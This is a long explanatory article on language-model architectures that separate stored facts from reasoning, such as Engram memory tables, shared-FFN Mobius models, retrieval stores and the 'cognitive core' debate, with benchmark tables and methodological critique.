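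The best position for the module is early enough that a lookup could save the model work, but late enough for attention to give the gate some context. An ordinary model needs several layers to assemble a name. In one published example, the hidden state at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents a country in the first few layers, then a title, and the person only by layer 6. In a 12-layer test model, the loss on unseen text was 1.808 without a memory and 1.770 with one at layer 2. Moving the memory to later layers gave worse results, but splitting it between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.768. The larger Engram models have 30 layers, with memories at layers 2 and 15.

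### Spending the same budget differently

For their main comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens. Both had 26.7 billion parameters in total and 3.8 billion active ones. One was a pure MoE model with 72 experts for the router to choose from in each layer. The other had 55 and used the parameters saved for a 5.7-billion-parameter Engram memory.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Pure MoE | With Engram | Gain |
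|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| DROP | Reasoning about a passage | 55.7 | 59.0 | 3.3 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| TriviaQA | General trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| PopQA | Facts about obscure subjects | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |

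The Engram model scored higher on all 27 benchmarks. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance, but each column comes from a single trained model, so the smallest differences may be noise.

Cheng and colleagues used smaller experiments to guide the choice of 5.7 billion. They trained models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters in total, about a tenth of them active, and moved a growing share of the inactive parameters from experts to memory. The loss was lowest when memory held 20–25% of the inactive parameters, and it rose on either side of that range. In the larger models, the loss fell from 1.7248 without a memory to 1.7109 with about 20%, which lowers perplexity by 1.4%. Models with about 60% memory performed only as well as those without one.

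The right-hand side of the U is a problem for moving most of a model into a table. Past a certain point, the model loses more from having fewer experts than it gains from more memory, because experts compute with the hidden state, while a table returns the same rows for the same words. Cheng and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

Outside tests found smaller gains. In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained MoE and Engram models with equal numbers of parameters and averaged their scores on nine benchmarks. With 2.8 billion parameters, Engram scored 52.43 and the MoE model 51.95. With 0.92 billion, Engram scored 45.03 and the MoE model 45.62. The reversal comes from one benchmark, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions. Both small models scored below the 62% that a model could get by always answering yes, so its results are weak evidence about either. Without BoolQ,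 Engram leads by about half a point at the smaller size and a quarter of a point at the larger.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Lite puts a much larger share of its parameters into memory than the optimum on DeepSeek's U-shaped curve. According to *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), tables for short token sequences hold 31.4 billion of the model's 68.5 billion parameters, or 46%. Meituan also trained a version that used all those parameters for extra experts instead, and the version with tables did better. The best share may therefore depend on the rest of the design. DeepSeek stayed close to its own optimum, with Engram accounting for 26% of the parameters in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

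*LoKiFormer* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a learned key-value memory to a mixture-of-experts model, which then reached the baseline's final loss in 7,500 training steps instead of 10,000. The paper also changed attention to blend neighbouring tokens first, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 1.33-fold speed-up came from the memory.

### Why reasoning gained more than recall of rare facts

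Engram gained 5.0 points on BBH, which tests reasoning, but only 0.2 on PopQA, which tests factual recall, although a memory for facts might be expected to help most on PopQA and least on BBH. One reason for the weak PopQA result is that the total number of parameters was fixed. The memory's parameters came from experts, which also store facts, so the model moved some facts to a different place but had no more room for them than before.

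Ablation, which means switching a component off to see which abilities suffer, supports this reading. When Cheng and colleagues suppressed the memory's output in the finished model, it kept 29–44% of its scores on factual benchmarks, with TriviaQA the lowest at 29%. On reading comprehension, where the passage contains the answer, it kept 81–93%, with the highest figure on a Chinese test called C3. The model had come to rely on the table for facts. Yet the matched pure MoE model, which had no table, scored only 1.9 points lower on TriviaQA, so the gain from adding the table was much smaller than the ablation alone would suggest.

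Cheng and colleagues warn that switching off the memory puts the network in an unfamiliar state, because the model never trained without it. This could add noise to the scores on tasks that mix several abilities. They therefore focus on factual recall and reading comprehension, the two extremes, and the ablation can't show how much the reasoning scores depend on the memory.

They propose that reasoning improved because lookups free the early layers from assembling names and phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else. Two measurements fit this account. When they converted each layer's hidden state into a prediction of the next token, the Engram model approached its final prediction in fewer layers than the MoE model. The internal representations at layer 5 of the Engram model also most resembled those at about layer 12 of the MoE model.

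This evidence is suggestive but indirect. The comparison of layers used the last tokens of named entities, where a lookup should save the most work, and the gap may be smaller for other tokens. An early, complete representation of "Diana, Princess of Wales" also doesn't prove that the model uses its later layers to reason better. In Merullo and colleagues' experiments, arithmetic and other exact skills also depended on narrowly used weights, so a table of token sequences could possibly hold some of that material too.

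Cheng and colleagues also argue that the memory handles short-range work that attention would otherwise do. They tested this after further training on long documents, using an Engram checkpoint whose loss had matched the MoE model's before that training. The Engram model found several planted facts in a long text 97.0% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the MoE model. *FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit on the hardest of its three retrieval tests. Adding its own reproduction of Engram to an ordinary Transformer lowered the score from 22.1% to 15.0% at 340 million parameters, and from 25.7% to 16.6% at 1 billion.

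Tests on much larger models show more clearly what the tables hold. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every table row to zero in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose tables have 51 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek | DeepSeek, tables zeroed | Qwen | Qwen, tables zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4 | 15.6 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| Natural Questions | 32.7 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
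| TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 89.5 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek lost about 70% of its PopQA score but only 17% of its TriviaQA score. Its answers remained well formed, but the facts in them were wrong. In the 27-billion-parameter research model, the TriviaQA score had fallen by 71%. DeepSeek has a far larger network and trained on over 170 times as much text, so it probably stored most of the well-known facts in its ordinary weights and the obscure ones in the table.

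The gate values support the same conclusion. For the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 on "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". When Chen and colleagues compressed the tables to about one bit per number, the model answered "Ellen Gilchrist" instead of the correct answer, Anthony Burgess. The compression lowered scores by 6.2 points on the quarter of PopQA with the least popular subjects and by 1.5 points on the quarter with the most popular.

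Zeroing the tables is still an ablation, so it has the weakness that Cheng and colleagues describe. DeepSeek scored well above Qwen on PopQA when both models were intact, but below it when their tables were zeroed. A large drop may therefore mean that more of a model's facts were stored in its tables during training. It doesn't show that the model would have learned fewer facts if it had been trained without them.

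### One memory for every layer

*Intern-S2-Mobius*, published in August 2026, suggests that ordinary models may waste parameters by storing the same fact in several layers. In Mobius, the FFNs of all the layers form one pool that each layer can use. Small versions join the FFNs end to end. In larger versions this would activate too many parameters, so the pool consists of blocks and each token uses only a few, as in an MoE. Each layer keeps its own attention, which the paper calls a reasoner.

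Sharing could help with questions like the one about *Frankenstein*. An ordinary model can't use a birth year stored below the layer where it identifies Mary Shelley, but in Mobius the later layers can still access it. The designers call this a backward residual connection. Their benchmarks don't test such two-step questions separately, so it is unclear how often the model benefits.

The Mobius team first trained Mobius, which has a shared memory, and an ordinary Transformer from scratch, each with 7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. Mobius reached the Transformer's final MMLU score with 62.6% of the data. If the result carries over to other tests, Mobius makes better use of parameters and training text. But the team reports only MMLU for this experiment, and MMLU mixes recall with reasoning, so we can't tell from a higher score which improved. The team also acknowledges that each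 pass through Mobius is less efficient, so using less data doesn't necessarily mean using less computation.

Their second experiment started from Qwen3.5-35B, a finished model. They converted it to the Mobius design, trained it on another trillion tokens, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The converted model answered benchmark questions nearly four times as fast as the original.

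| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-35B | Mobius-35B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 85.3 | 89.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 21.4 | 28.9 |
| HMMT 2026 (competition mathematics) | 78.5 | 85.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| UGD hard | 78.0 | 73.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 22.4 | 19.1 |
| Biology-Instructions | 3.8 | 51.4 |

Most of the speed came from shorter chains of thought. On one linear algebra question, both models chose the right option, but Qwen wrote 2,364 tokens and Mobius wrote 516. Nearly half of Qwen's text repeated the derivation and checked it again. The Mobius team suspects that its model does more of its reasoning in the hidden states, but hasn't established this.

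The extra training is at least as plausible a cause. Reinforcement learning can teach an ordinary model to write shorter answers, and training on a trillion more tokens can raise its scores. The jump from 3.8 to 51.4 on Biology-Instructions looks like the effect of training on similar tasks, since rearranging the FFNs is unlikely to produce it. To separate the effect of the training from that of the rearrangement, the team would have had to give the unchanged Qwen model the same additional training. Neither experiment enlarged the memory while leaving the attention layers unchanged, so Mobius offers no evidence yet that knowledge can grow independently.

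### Enlarging the store on its own

Cheng and colleagues ran that test on Engram. They attached tables of roughly 260,000 to 10 million slots to the same MoE model of about 3 billion parameters, adding up to 13 billion parameters. Each time the table grew by a given factor, the loss fell by about the same amount, while the computation per token did not change.

Cheng and colleagues also enlarged the memory of their main model from 5.7 to 18.5 billion parameters without changing the experts. Scores rose on 23 of the 27 benchmarks. PopQA rose by 1.8 points, a much larger gain than when the memory had to replace experts, which supports the idea that the fixed budget had limited the model's knowledge of rare facts. BBH rose by a further 1.6 points and MMLU by only 0.2. Scores on two programming tests fell by 2.0 and 2.4 points. They think the larger table needed more training, because its advantage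 in loss was still growing when they stopped.

Enlarging the memory tables further may improve a model less than the drop in loss suggests. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, by the developers of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reports that larger tables kept lowering the loss while accuracy on benchmarks levelled off. With a fixed number of parameters, the split between the tables and the rest of the model that gave the lowest loss also didn't give the best accuracy. This weakens any forecast based on Cheng and colleagues' curve, which measures only loss.

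In the *FactorEngram* experiments, the added memory helped the smaller model but made almost no difference to the larger one. Yang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced Engram with 1 billion table parameters on a 340-million-parameter Transformer, and perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 23.2 to 22.3. With a 1-billion-parameter Transformer and 2 billion table parameters, perplexity was 15.57 without the memory and 15.60 with it, and average accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Their own design, which splits each entry into components with separate gates, didn't improve on 15.57 either. By default they place the memory at layers 10 and 12, much later than Cheng and colleagues recommend, and the placement may explain part of the difference.

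Apple's hierarchical memories fetch a whole block of parameters for each context instead of a few rows for each token. In *Pretraining with Hierarchical Memories*, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) sort the training documents into topics and subtopics, each with its own block of extra FFN weights. Text about a topic trains the blocks for that topic, while all text trains the small shared model. Rare facts therefore tend to collect in the blocks and common knowledge in the shared model. A 160-million-parameter model that fetched 18 million parameters from a bank of 4.6 billion performed about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size. The researchers also tried banks of over 21 billion parameters.

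The memory bank in the Apple design alone has more than ten times as many parameters as the ordinary model whose performance the design matches. The design still saves computation and fast memory, which matters on a phone with plenty of storage and a small processor. Engram, by contrast, outperformed a comparison model with the same number of parameters.

A store of readable text can grow without any training. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao and colleagues (2024) gave existing models access to stores of up to 1.4 trillion tokens. Performance on language modelling and several other tasks kept improving as the store grew, with no obvious limit. On questions that depend heavily on knowledge, a small model with a large store beat a larger model without one. This is the most direct evidence that stored knowledge can grow independently of the model,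 because only the store changed.

Higher-quality text can partly make up for a smaller collection. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built a smaller, filtered collection that fits on one machine. Retrieving from it improved the scores of models with 8 to 70 billion parameters by 10% on MMLU and 19% on the MATH benchmark, relative to the same models without retrieval. Some of that benefit may come from worked examples and explanations, which the fact stores of LMLM and Co-LMLM leave out.

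Both text projects use RAG, so their models keep all the knowledge in their parameters. The results show that a store can grow while the model stays the same size, but not that facts can be removed from the model without harming its other abilities. Co-LMLM comes closer to testing both together, but it reports only perplexity for its largest store.

### Where the cost goes

A memory that needs little computation still takes up space. The tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash occupy 203 gigabytes. According to Chen and colleagues, storing them on a machine's eight graphics processors takes 23.6 gibibytes of each processor's memory and leaves a ninth as much room for the stored keys and values of users' conversations. The alternative is the machine's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper but slower to access.

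Engram suits this arrangement because the text determines the addresses. The system can therefore start fetching the rows for layer 2 while the processors are still working on layer 1. Cheng and colleagues tested it with a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on different hardware and software.

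| Test | Tokens per second, no table | With a table in ordinary memory | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 4B model | 9,032 | 8,858 | 1.9% |
| Cheng and colleagues, 8B model | 6,316 | 6,140 | 2.8% |
| Ma and colleagues, 4B model | 6,184 | 5,684 | 8.1% |
| Ma and colleagues, 8B model | 4,186 | 3,910 | 6.6% |

The slowdown was modest in every test, but the "under 3%" figure seems to depend on the equipment. All four base models were dense, so the tests don't show how the fetches would interact with the heavy traffic between processors in a large MoE. Ma and colleagues also discarded the retrieved vectors after computing them, because they had no trained Engram model to run.

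Speed of access matters more than the amount of data. Each token needs only about 5 kilobytes per Engram layer, so at 70,000 tokens per second, two layers require 0.7 gigabytes per second, a small fraction of what the connection can carry. But in Ma and colleagues' example, the rows for layer 2 must arrive within about 56 millionths of a second, the time needed to compute one layer. They propose a pool of memory that several servers share over a fast link called CXL. The 4-billion-parameter model ran at 5,614 tokens per second with the shared pool, compared with 5,684 with each server's own memory.

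Compression can bring most of the table back onto the graphics processors. Chen and colleagues keep a one-bit version of every row there and store finer corrections in ordinary memory. The rough version is accurate enough to compute the gate, so the system fetches corrections only for the lookups that most influence the output, which tend to involve rare names. This cut the memory the tables use on each processor from 23.6 to 3.0 gibibytes and raised throughput by 11–31% compared with keeping the full tables there. Accuracy on PopQA fell by about 1 point at 1.5 bits per number and 0.2 points at 2.1 bits.

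It is harder to reduce the resources needed to train a large table. Standard training methods keep extra running statistics for every parameter, including those in rows that few texts use. DeepSeek switched to a method that stores fewer of these statistics, and it spread the tables across many processors. *Memory Grafting* reports that Engram's training efficiency began to decline once memory made up more than 70% of a model's parameters.

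Their solution is to fill the table without training it. They run an existing model, such as Qwen3.5-35B, over the million most frequent sequences of two, three and four tokens, and store its hidden state at the end of each. A new model then learns to use these entries without changing them, and uses an ordinary Engram table for other sequences. With 2.8 billion trainable parameters, this raised the average score from Engram's 52.43 to 53.86. Some of the improvement probably comes from the larger model's knowledge, which the Engram baseline didn't have. The stored entries also cover only frequent sequences, whereas Chen and colleagues found that rare names depend most on the table. None of the nine benchmarks tests obscure facts.

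## How well can a model reason with facts it does not hold?

A larger store helps only if the core can reason with the facts it fetches, and experiments have not yet settled whether it can. Engram raised scores on reasoning tests, but it works alongside a large network that already holds plenty of knowledge. The LMLMs are too small for tests that need long chains of inference. Some researchers expect a small core with little memorised knowledge to reason very well, while others think being good at a subject depends on already knowing a lot about it.

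### The "cognitive core"

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the small core its best-known name, the "cognitive core". In a 2025 post, quoted in a comment on *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he described it as "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". He gave his reasons later that year in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

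Karpathy thinks training on internet text has two unrelated effects. The model picks up facts, and it develops general methods for solving problems. He thinks the facts probably hold models back, because models rely on them too much and do badly on problems unlike anything online. People memorise poorly, which forces them to look for general patterns. He therefore wants researchers to find ways to remove much of the knowledge while keeping the problem-solving methods. He guesses that the remaining core could work very well with about a billion parameters. When asked a factual question, it would detect that it lacked the answer and look it up.

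Karpathy doesn't think anyone can train such a core directly on today's web pages. In a 2024 comment that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, he wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. He concluded that models must get larger before they can get smaller, because large models have to help rewrite the data. Guo and Chen also use "entangled", but for a problem in the weights. If Karpathy is right, a new architecture wouldn't be enough, since the core would still have to learn reasoning from text full of facts.

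Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, doubts that reasoning can be separated from facts. People learn a technique from concrete examples and only later apply it generally. A model's skill may likewise depend on the many examples it has stored. If so, removing the examples would remove the skill. He also suggests that broad concepts may need a lot of parameters. A small model might recognise dogs, while a large one also represents animals and pets.

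Karpathy conceded to Patel that a core would need some basic knowledge, because a model that looks up everything "can't think in your head". The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much knowledge reasoning needs, which may depend on the subject. A sudoku puzzle comes with all its rules, but a doctor has to know which diseases cause a symptom before reasoning about a diagnosis.

### How many parameters a fact takes

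The space that facts occupy limits how much smaller a core could be. In 2024 Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured this space by training models on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, a university, an employer and a few other details. They chose most of these values at random, so they could calculate how much information the biographies contained. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities contains $\log_2 67{,}200 \approx 16$ bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A university drawn from 300 contains about 8 bits.

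Models across a wide range of sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Models without FFNs also stored close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 appearances. Attention weights can therefore hold facts about as efficiently as FFNs, which is a problem for designs that assume facts belong in the FFNs.

The number of parameters needed to memorise a database is then roughly

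$$\text{parameters} \approx \frac{\text{number of facts} \times \text{bits per fact}}{\text{bits per parameter}}.$$

LMLM's database has 54.6 million facts. If each takes 50 bits, a fairly generous assumption, a model would need about 1.4 billion parameters to store them all.

| Assumed size of a fact | At 2 bits per parameter | At 1 bit per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (a random birth date) | 0.4 billion | 0.9 billion |
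| 50 bits | 1.4 billion | 2.7 billion |
| 100 bits | 2.7 billion | 5.5 billion |

Even the lowest estimate is above the 382 million parameters of the largest LMLM. Moving facts into a store could therefore help a small model a lot. But a model with a trillion parameters could in principle hold 40 billion facts of 50 bits each, so lack of space doesn't explain why large models get obscure facts wrong.

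The number of times a model sees each fact is a more likely explanation. Allen-Zhu and his co-author also mixed the biographies with seven times as much useless text. When the model saw each useful fact 100 times, the useless text cut its capacity for those facts by a factor of 20. Labeling the useful text, as a web address labels a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. An editor has to write a fact into a readable store only once, and this may matter more to a very large model than the space saved.

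These figures come from artificial facts, but other work suggests that models store facts efficiently. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, with a method for constructing FFNs that store a given set of facts at close to the best possible rate.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on up to 1,400 factual questions, some as obscure as the research field of a scientist with a few dozen citations. Across 93 models of known size, the score rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models scored hardly higher than older ones of the same size. Accuracy improved by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would have improved by 1.29 points a month if models' efficiency at storing facts had grown as fast as their efficiency at other tasks.

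Li concludes that better training can compress reasoning, but not facts, into fewer parameters. This supports Karpathy's expectation that small cores will keep improving. The link with model size probably looks tighter than it is, because Li discarded questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. More importantly, every model in the comparison kept its facts, so the results can't show how well a model would reason without them.

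### A proof that lookup needs fewer parameters

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved that memorising has a limit that lookup avoids. They treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Mary Shelley, birth year, 1797". Suppose there are $|N|$ names, and attribute $a$ can take $|V_a|$ different values. The number of possible databases is then

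$$\Big(\prod_a |V_a|\Big)^{|N|}.$$

A model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each can have at most $2^{bP}$ different settings. Two different databases need two different settings, because a model that gives the same answers can't be right about both. There must therefore be at least as many settings as databases, and taking logarithms gives

$$P \;\ge\; \frac{|N|}{b}\sum_a \log_2 |V_a|.$$

The number of parameters must grow in proportion to the number of names. This follows from counting, so it holds for any architecture, but it assumes that the model recalls everything perfectly and that any combination of values is possible. Real facts follow patterns. For example, someone born in Japan probably has a Japanese name, so a model can store such facts with fewer parameters. In the team's experiments, smaller models were enough when the facts were correlated.

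For lookup, the researchers describe a Transformer of at most eight layers that can answer a question from any database:

1. Attention recognises the fixed wording around the name and so identifies the attribute, such as birth year.
2. The model writes the start of a database request for that attribute.
3. It copies the name from the question into the request.
4. When the database returns a value, the model copies it into the answer.

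None of these steps depends on how many names there are, so the same model works with a database of any size. The number of parameters it needs grows at most with the square of the number of attributes. That suits KARLA, which has 99 relations, much better than LMLM, whose annotator created 8.5 million relation names.

The researchers then trained very small models, with two layers and at most 600,000 parameters. Models that memorised needed about 8 more parameters for each additional fact. The average fact in this experiment contained 7.8 bits, so these models stored roughly 1 bit per parameter, in line with Allen-Zhu's lower figure. Models that could look facts up stopped needing more parameters at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts than that, they tended to memorise the training database and fail on new databases, so giving a model access to a database doesn't guarantee that it learns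 to use it.

In a 2026 talk about the same project, Odonnat reported results for existing models with up to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning them to memorise thousands of new facts lowered their scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Teaching them to look up the facts left the scores almost unchanged and took far fewer training steps.

These results are strong evidence that lookup is the more efficient way to recite facts. The questions don't test reasoning, because each one names the person and the attribute, and the answer is the value in the database. The proof also assumes that the database always returns the right entry, but Co-LMLM's errors suggest that finding the entry is often the hardest part.

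### Good mathematics scores from little text

*HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a small reasoning core. The paper describes a model with 1 billion parameters, trained from scratch in 46 hours for about $1,500. The model has a fast module and a slow one. For each token, it runs the fast module three times and the slow module once, then repeats the cycle. Reusing the same weights gives it about four times as much computation per token as its size would suggest.

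The training data consisted entirely of instructions with responses, and the loss was computed only on the responses. The model was trained on 40 billion different tokens, some of them more than once, while other small models are trained on trillions. The table compares the model with several of these small models and with an ordinary Transformer that had the same type of data, training objective and total computation. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

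| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | 1B | 0.06 trillion | 60.7 | 84.5 | 56.2 |
| Ordinary Transformer, same approach | 1B | 0.17 trillion | 53.2 | 75.1 | 48.4 |
| Ouro | 1.4B | 7 trillion | 67.4 | 78.9 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2B | 36 trillion | 64.5 | 53.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 9 trillion | 58.0 | 77.7 | 48.0 |
| Olmo 3 | 7B | 6 trillion | 65.8 | 75.5 | 40.0 |

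HRM-Text has the highest scores in mathematics but trails three of the larger models on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge. The researchers take this as a sign that a compact model can learn to reason while memorising far fewer facts. They suggest combining such a model with a separate store of facts, but they haven't built such a system.

Much of the model's performance comes from its training data. An ordinary Transformer trained the same way matches Olmo 3 on GSM8K and beats it on MATH. The training mixture includes OpenMathInstruct 2, which Nvidia researchers built from the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. High scores on those two tests therefore show that the model learned this kind of problem well, but they may be weak evidence of how well it would solve unfamiliar kinds.

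HRM-Text also holds some facts. Its data includes millions of question-and-answer documents rewritten from Wikipedia, and it scores 60.7% on MMLU, where guessing would average 25%. Replacing the ordinary Transformer with the new architecture raised the MMLU score by 7.6 points and the MATH score by 7.8, so it helped about as much on MMLU, which mixes knowledge and reasoning, as on mathematics.

Its score on DROP is more relevant to a model with a store, because DROP tests reasoning about a supplied passage. HRM-Text scored 82.2%, compared with 71.5% for Olmo 3. Some test questions overlapped with the training data, but HRM-Text still scored 81.1% on the rest. Small models can evidently reason well about short passages that contain everything they need, although here too the training data included similar questions from the same benchmark.

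### The same problem in an invented world

When a model reasons well about Mary Shelley, it may be using remembered facts to fill in steps that the text leaves out. Researchers can prevent this by testing the model on an invented world that no model has read about.

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two matching collections of documents, one about real people and places and the other with the same links and relations but invented names. A question such as "Where was the author of *Frankenstein* born?" would have a counterpart about an imaginary novel that takes exactly the same steps to answer. The researchers called the difference between a model's scores on the two collections its knowledge advantage. Letting the model retrieve documents narrowed this gap but did not close it.

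This seems to support Goedecke, since the models did worse with unfamiliar facts even when they could look them up. But retrieval doesn't always find every document a question needs, and a model can fill the gaps from memory only in the real world, not the invented one. Failed searches could therefore explain part of the difference in performance. Familiar names also provide clues, because a model already knows that Geneva is a city. Supplying all the necessary documents, with a short description of each invented name, would give a better measure of how much the reasoning itself suffers.

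*PhantomWiki* (Gong and colleagues, 2025) creates a new fictional community for each test, with articles about its members' families, friends and jobs. It can make the questions longer to test reasoning, or add articles to test retrieval. Both were surprisingly difficult for leading models at the time. The benchmark has no matching test about a real community, so these scores can't show how much better the models would have done with familiar people.

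### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

A separated model mostly reasons about text it has just fetched, while an ordinary one uses facts stored in its weights. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) compared the two by giving large models the same invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The models could generally make more kinds of inference from facts in the prompt, such as reversing a relation or drawing a conclusion from two statements. Fine-tuned models often failed to make these inferences, although there were exceptions when a reversal was part of a larger body of connected facts.

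This is good evidence for keeping new facts in a readable store, but better training data can reduce the disadvantage of storing them in the weights. Lampinen and colleagues improved the fine-tuned models by adding written inferences to their training data. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) similarly reports that models trained on one repeated statement of a fact were much worse at applying it or combining it with other facts than models trained on varied examples. Different recall questions and paraphrases helped even when none of them showed the fact being used in these ways.

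A model can probably reason fairly well from memory with a famous fact, because the fact appears on the web in thousands of different sentences. A rare fact may appear in only one or two, so a store should help most with rare facts, for inference as well as recall.

Questions that need two steps are harder when the model can't write out the intermediate steps. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) fine-tuned models on invented facts and asked questions that required combining them. The models failed if both facts were new, but could succeed if one was new and they had learned the other in their original training. Allen-Zhu's test with birth years showed that answering without written steps is also unreliable when both facts are in the prompt.

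A chain of lookups could help here, because the result of the first would appear as text and work like a written reasoning step. The published tests of LMLM and Co-LMLM consist mostly of questions about single facts, so they don't show how well this would work.

### Do procedures belong in the store?

Ruis and colleagues found that mathematical answers depend mainly on documents that demonstrate a method. If this is right, a store of only names and dates would leave out the knowledge that matters most for such answers. If methods stay in the core, the core has to be large enough to hold them.

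Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, built a store of methods. They took public examples of models solving problems and had another model break each solution into smaller questions, each with a short general procedure for answering it. The store has 32 million entries, and the procedures average about 208 tokens.

To use the store, the system begins the model's thinking with a sentence that prompts it to describe a similar but more basic problem. The system uses this description as a search query to retrieve several procedures, then has the model make separate attempts with each. It favours the shorter attempts because models tend to write more when they are uncertain.

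The researchers tested three reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and programming. With the larger number of attempts, the full method improved accuracy by an average of 19.5% over a model without retrieval, but by 8.9% over a model that made the same number of attempts and chose among them by length. The procedures therefore account for only about half the improvement.

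Retrieving ordinary documents was much less useful, and sometimes lowered scores. The documents came from the web collection of Lyu and colleagues, which had helped models that weren't trained to write long chains of reasoning. A reasoning model may already know most of the background facts in these problems, but it can still benefit from a suggestion about which method to try.

These results show that a store of methods can add to a capable core. They don't show that the store could replace the methods in the weights, because all three models could already solve many of the problems without the store. A model also needs considerable skill to recognise that a retrieved procedure fits, adapt it to new numbers and carry it out correctly.

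Keeping many procedures in a small model's weights can reduce its accuracy. In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on the rules of simulated worlds. The model predicted the result of an action correctly 98.7% of the time when the training data covered 5 types of action, but its accuracy on the same questions about those 5 fell to 47.7% when the data covered 20. The amount of training stayed the same, so the model probably saw fewer examples of each action, which could explain much of the drop.

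A wider variety of situations also helped the model learn which actions were allowed, raising its accuracy from 39.0% to 61.8% without any additional training steps. Someone building a reasoning core could therefore remove many facts from its data but would still need plenty of varied examples. It makes sense to keep constantly used methods, such as arithmetic and checking an answer, in the weights. Specialised methods are better candidates for a store, although nobody seems to have trained a core with methods divided this way.

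### Knowing what to look up

A model can't look up a fact unless something prompts it to. Crespin and colleagues point out that population is an obvious thing to look up about Paris, but it is much less clear what to look up about 9-hydroxyrisperidone. A model that has never encountered this name can't identify it as a drug, so it has no basis for looking up side effects rather than population.

Before the model starts writing, KARLA uses a search program to identify the people, places and things in the prompt, and a small language model helps choose between entries with similar names. The system then inserts a short description of each one. Once 9-hydroxyrisperidone is described as an antipsychotic drug, general knowledge about drugs is enough for the core to suggest sensible lookups. The core needs general knowledge of what kinds of things exist and which questions apply to each kind, but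 not the individual facts.

The missing fact is harder to find if it concerns a danger or connection that the user hasn't mentioned. If a parent asks for breakfast ideas for a ten-month-old, suggesting porridge with honey would be a serious mistake, because honey can cause botulism in babies under one. A model that lacks this fact may not detect the gap, since it can already describe honey and the parent didn't ask about safety. LMLM and Co-LMLM look up a fact when they are about to state one, and a recipe contains no obvious trigger for a lookup.

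A core could learn a general rule to check the safety of any food it suggests for a baby. But it would need many such rules to cover medicine, law, engineering and other fields, and together they would be a large body of knowledge. Searching with the whole question, as RAG does, may find a warning that the model would not have searched for itself. This works less well when a fact's relevance becomes clear only after several steps of reasoning, as with a theorem from another branch of mathematics.

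Expertise includes knowing that a problem resembles another one, or that an assumption needs checking, and a core without that knowledge may never make the right search. This is the best argument for Goedecke's position, and it supports keeping a broad outline of each subject in the weights, which is close to Karpathy's basic curriculum. Nobody has established how large that outline must be.

### What the leading models do

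The leading developers' assistants can search the web, but the underlying models also hold enormous amounts of knowledge. In April 2026, Li used the link between factual accuracy and model size to estimate the size of closed models. Several were plausibly larger than the largest open model in the study, which had 1.6 trillion parameters, though a model's true size could easily be three times the estimate or a third of it.

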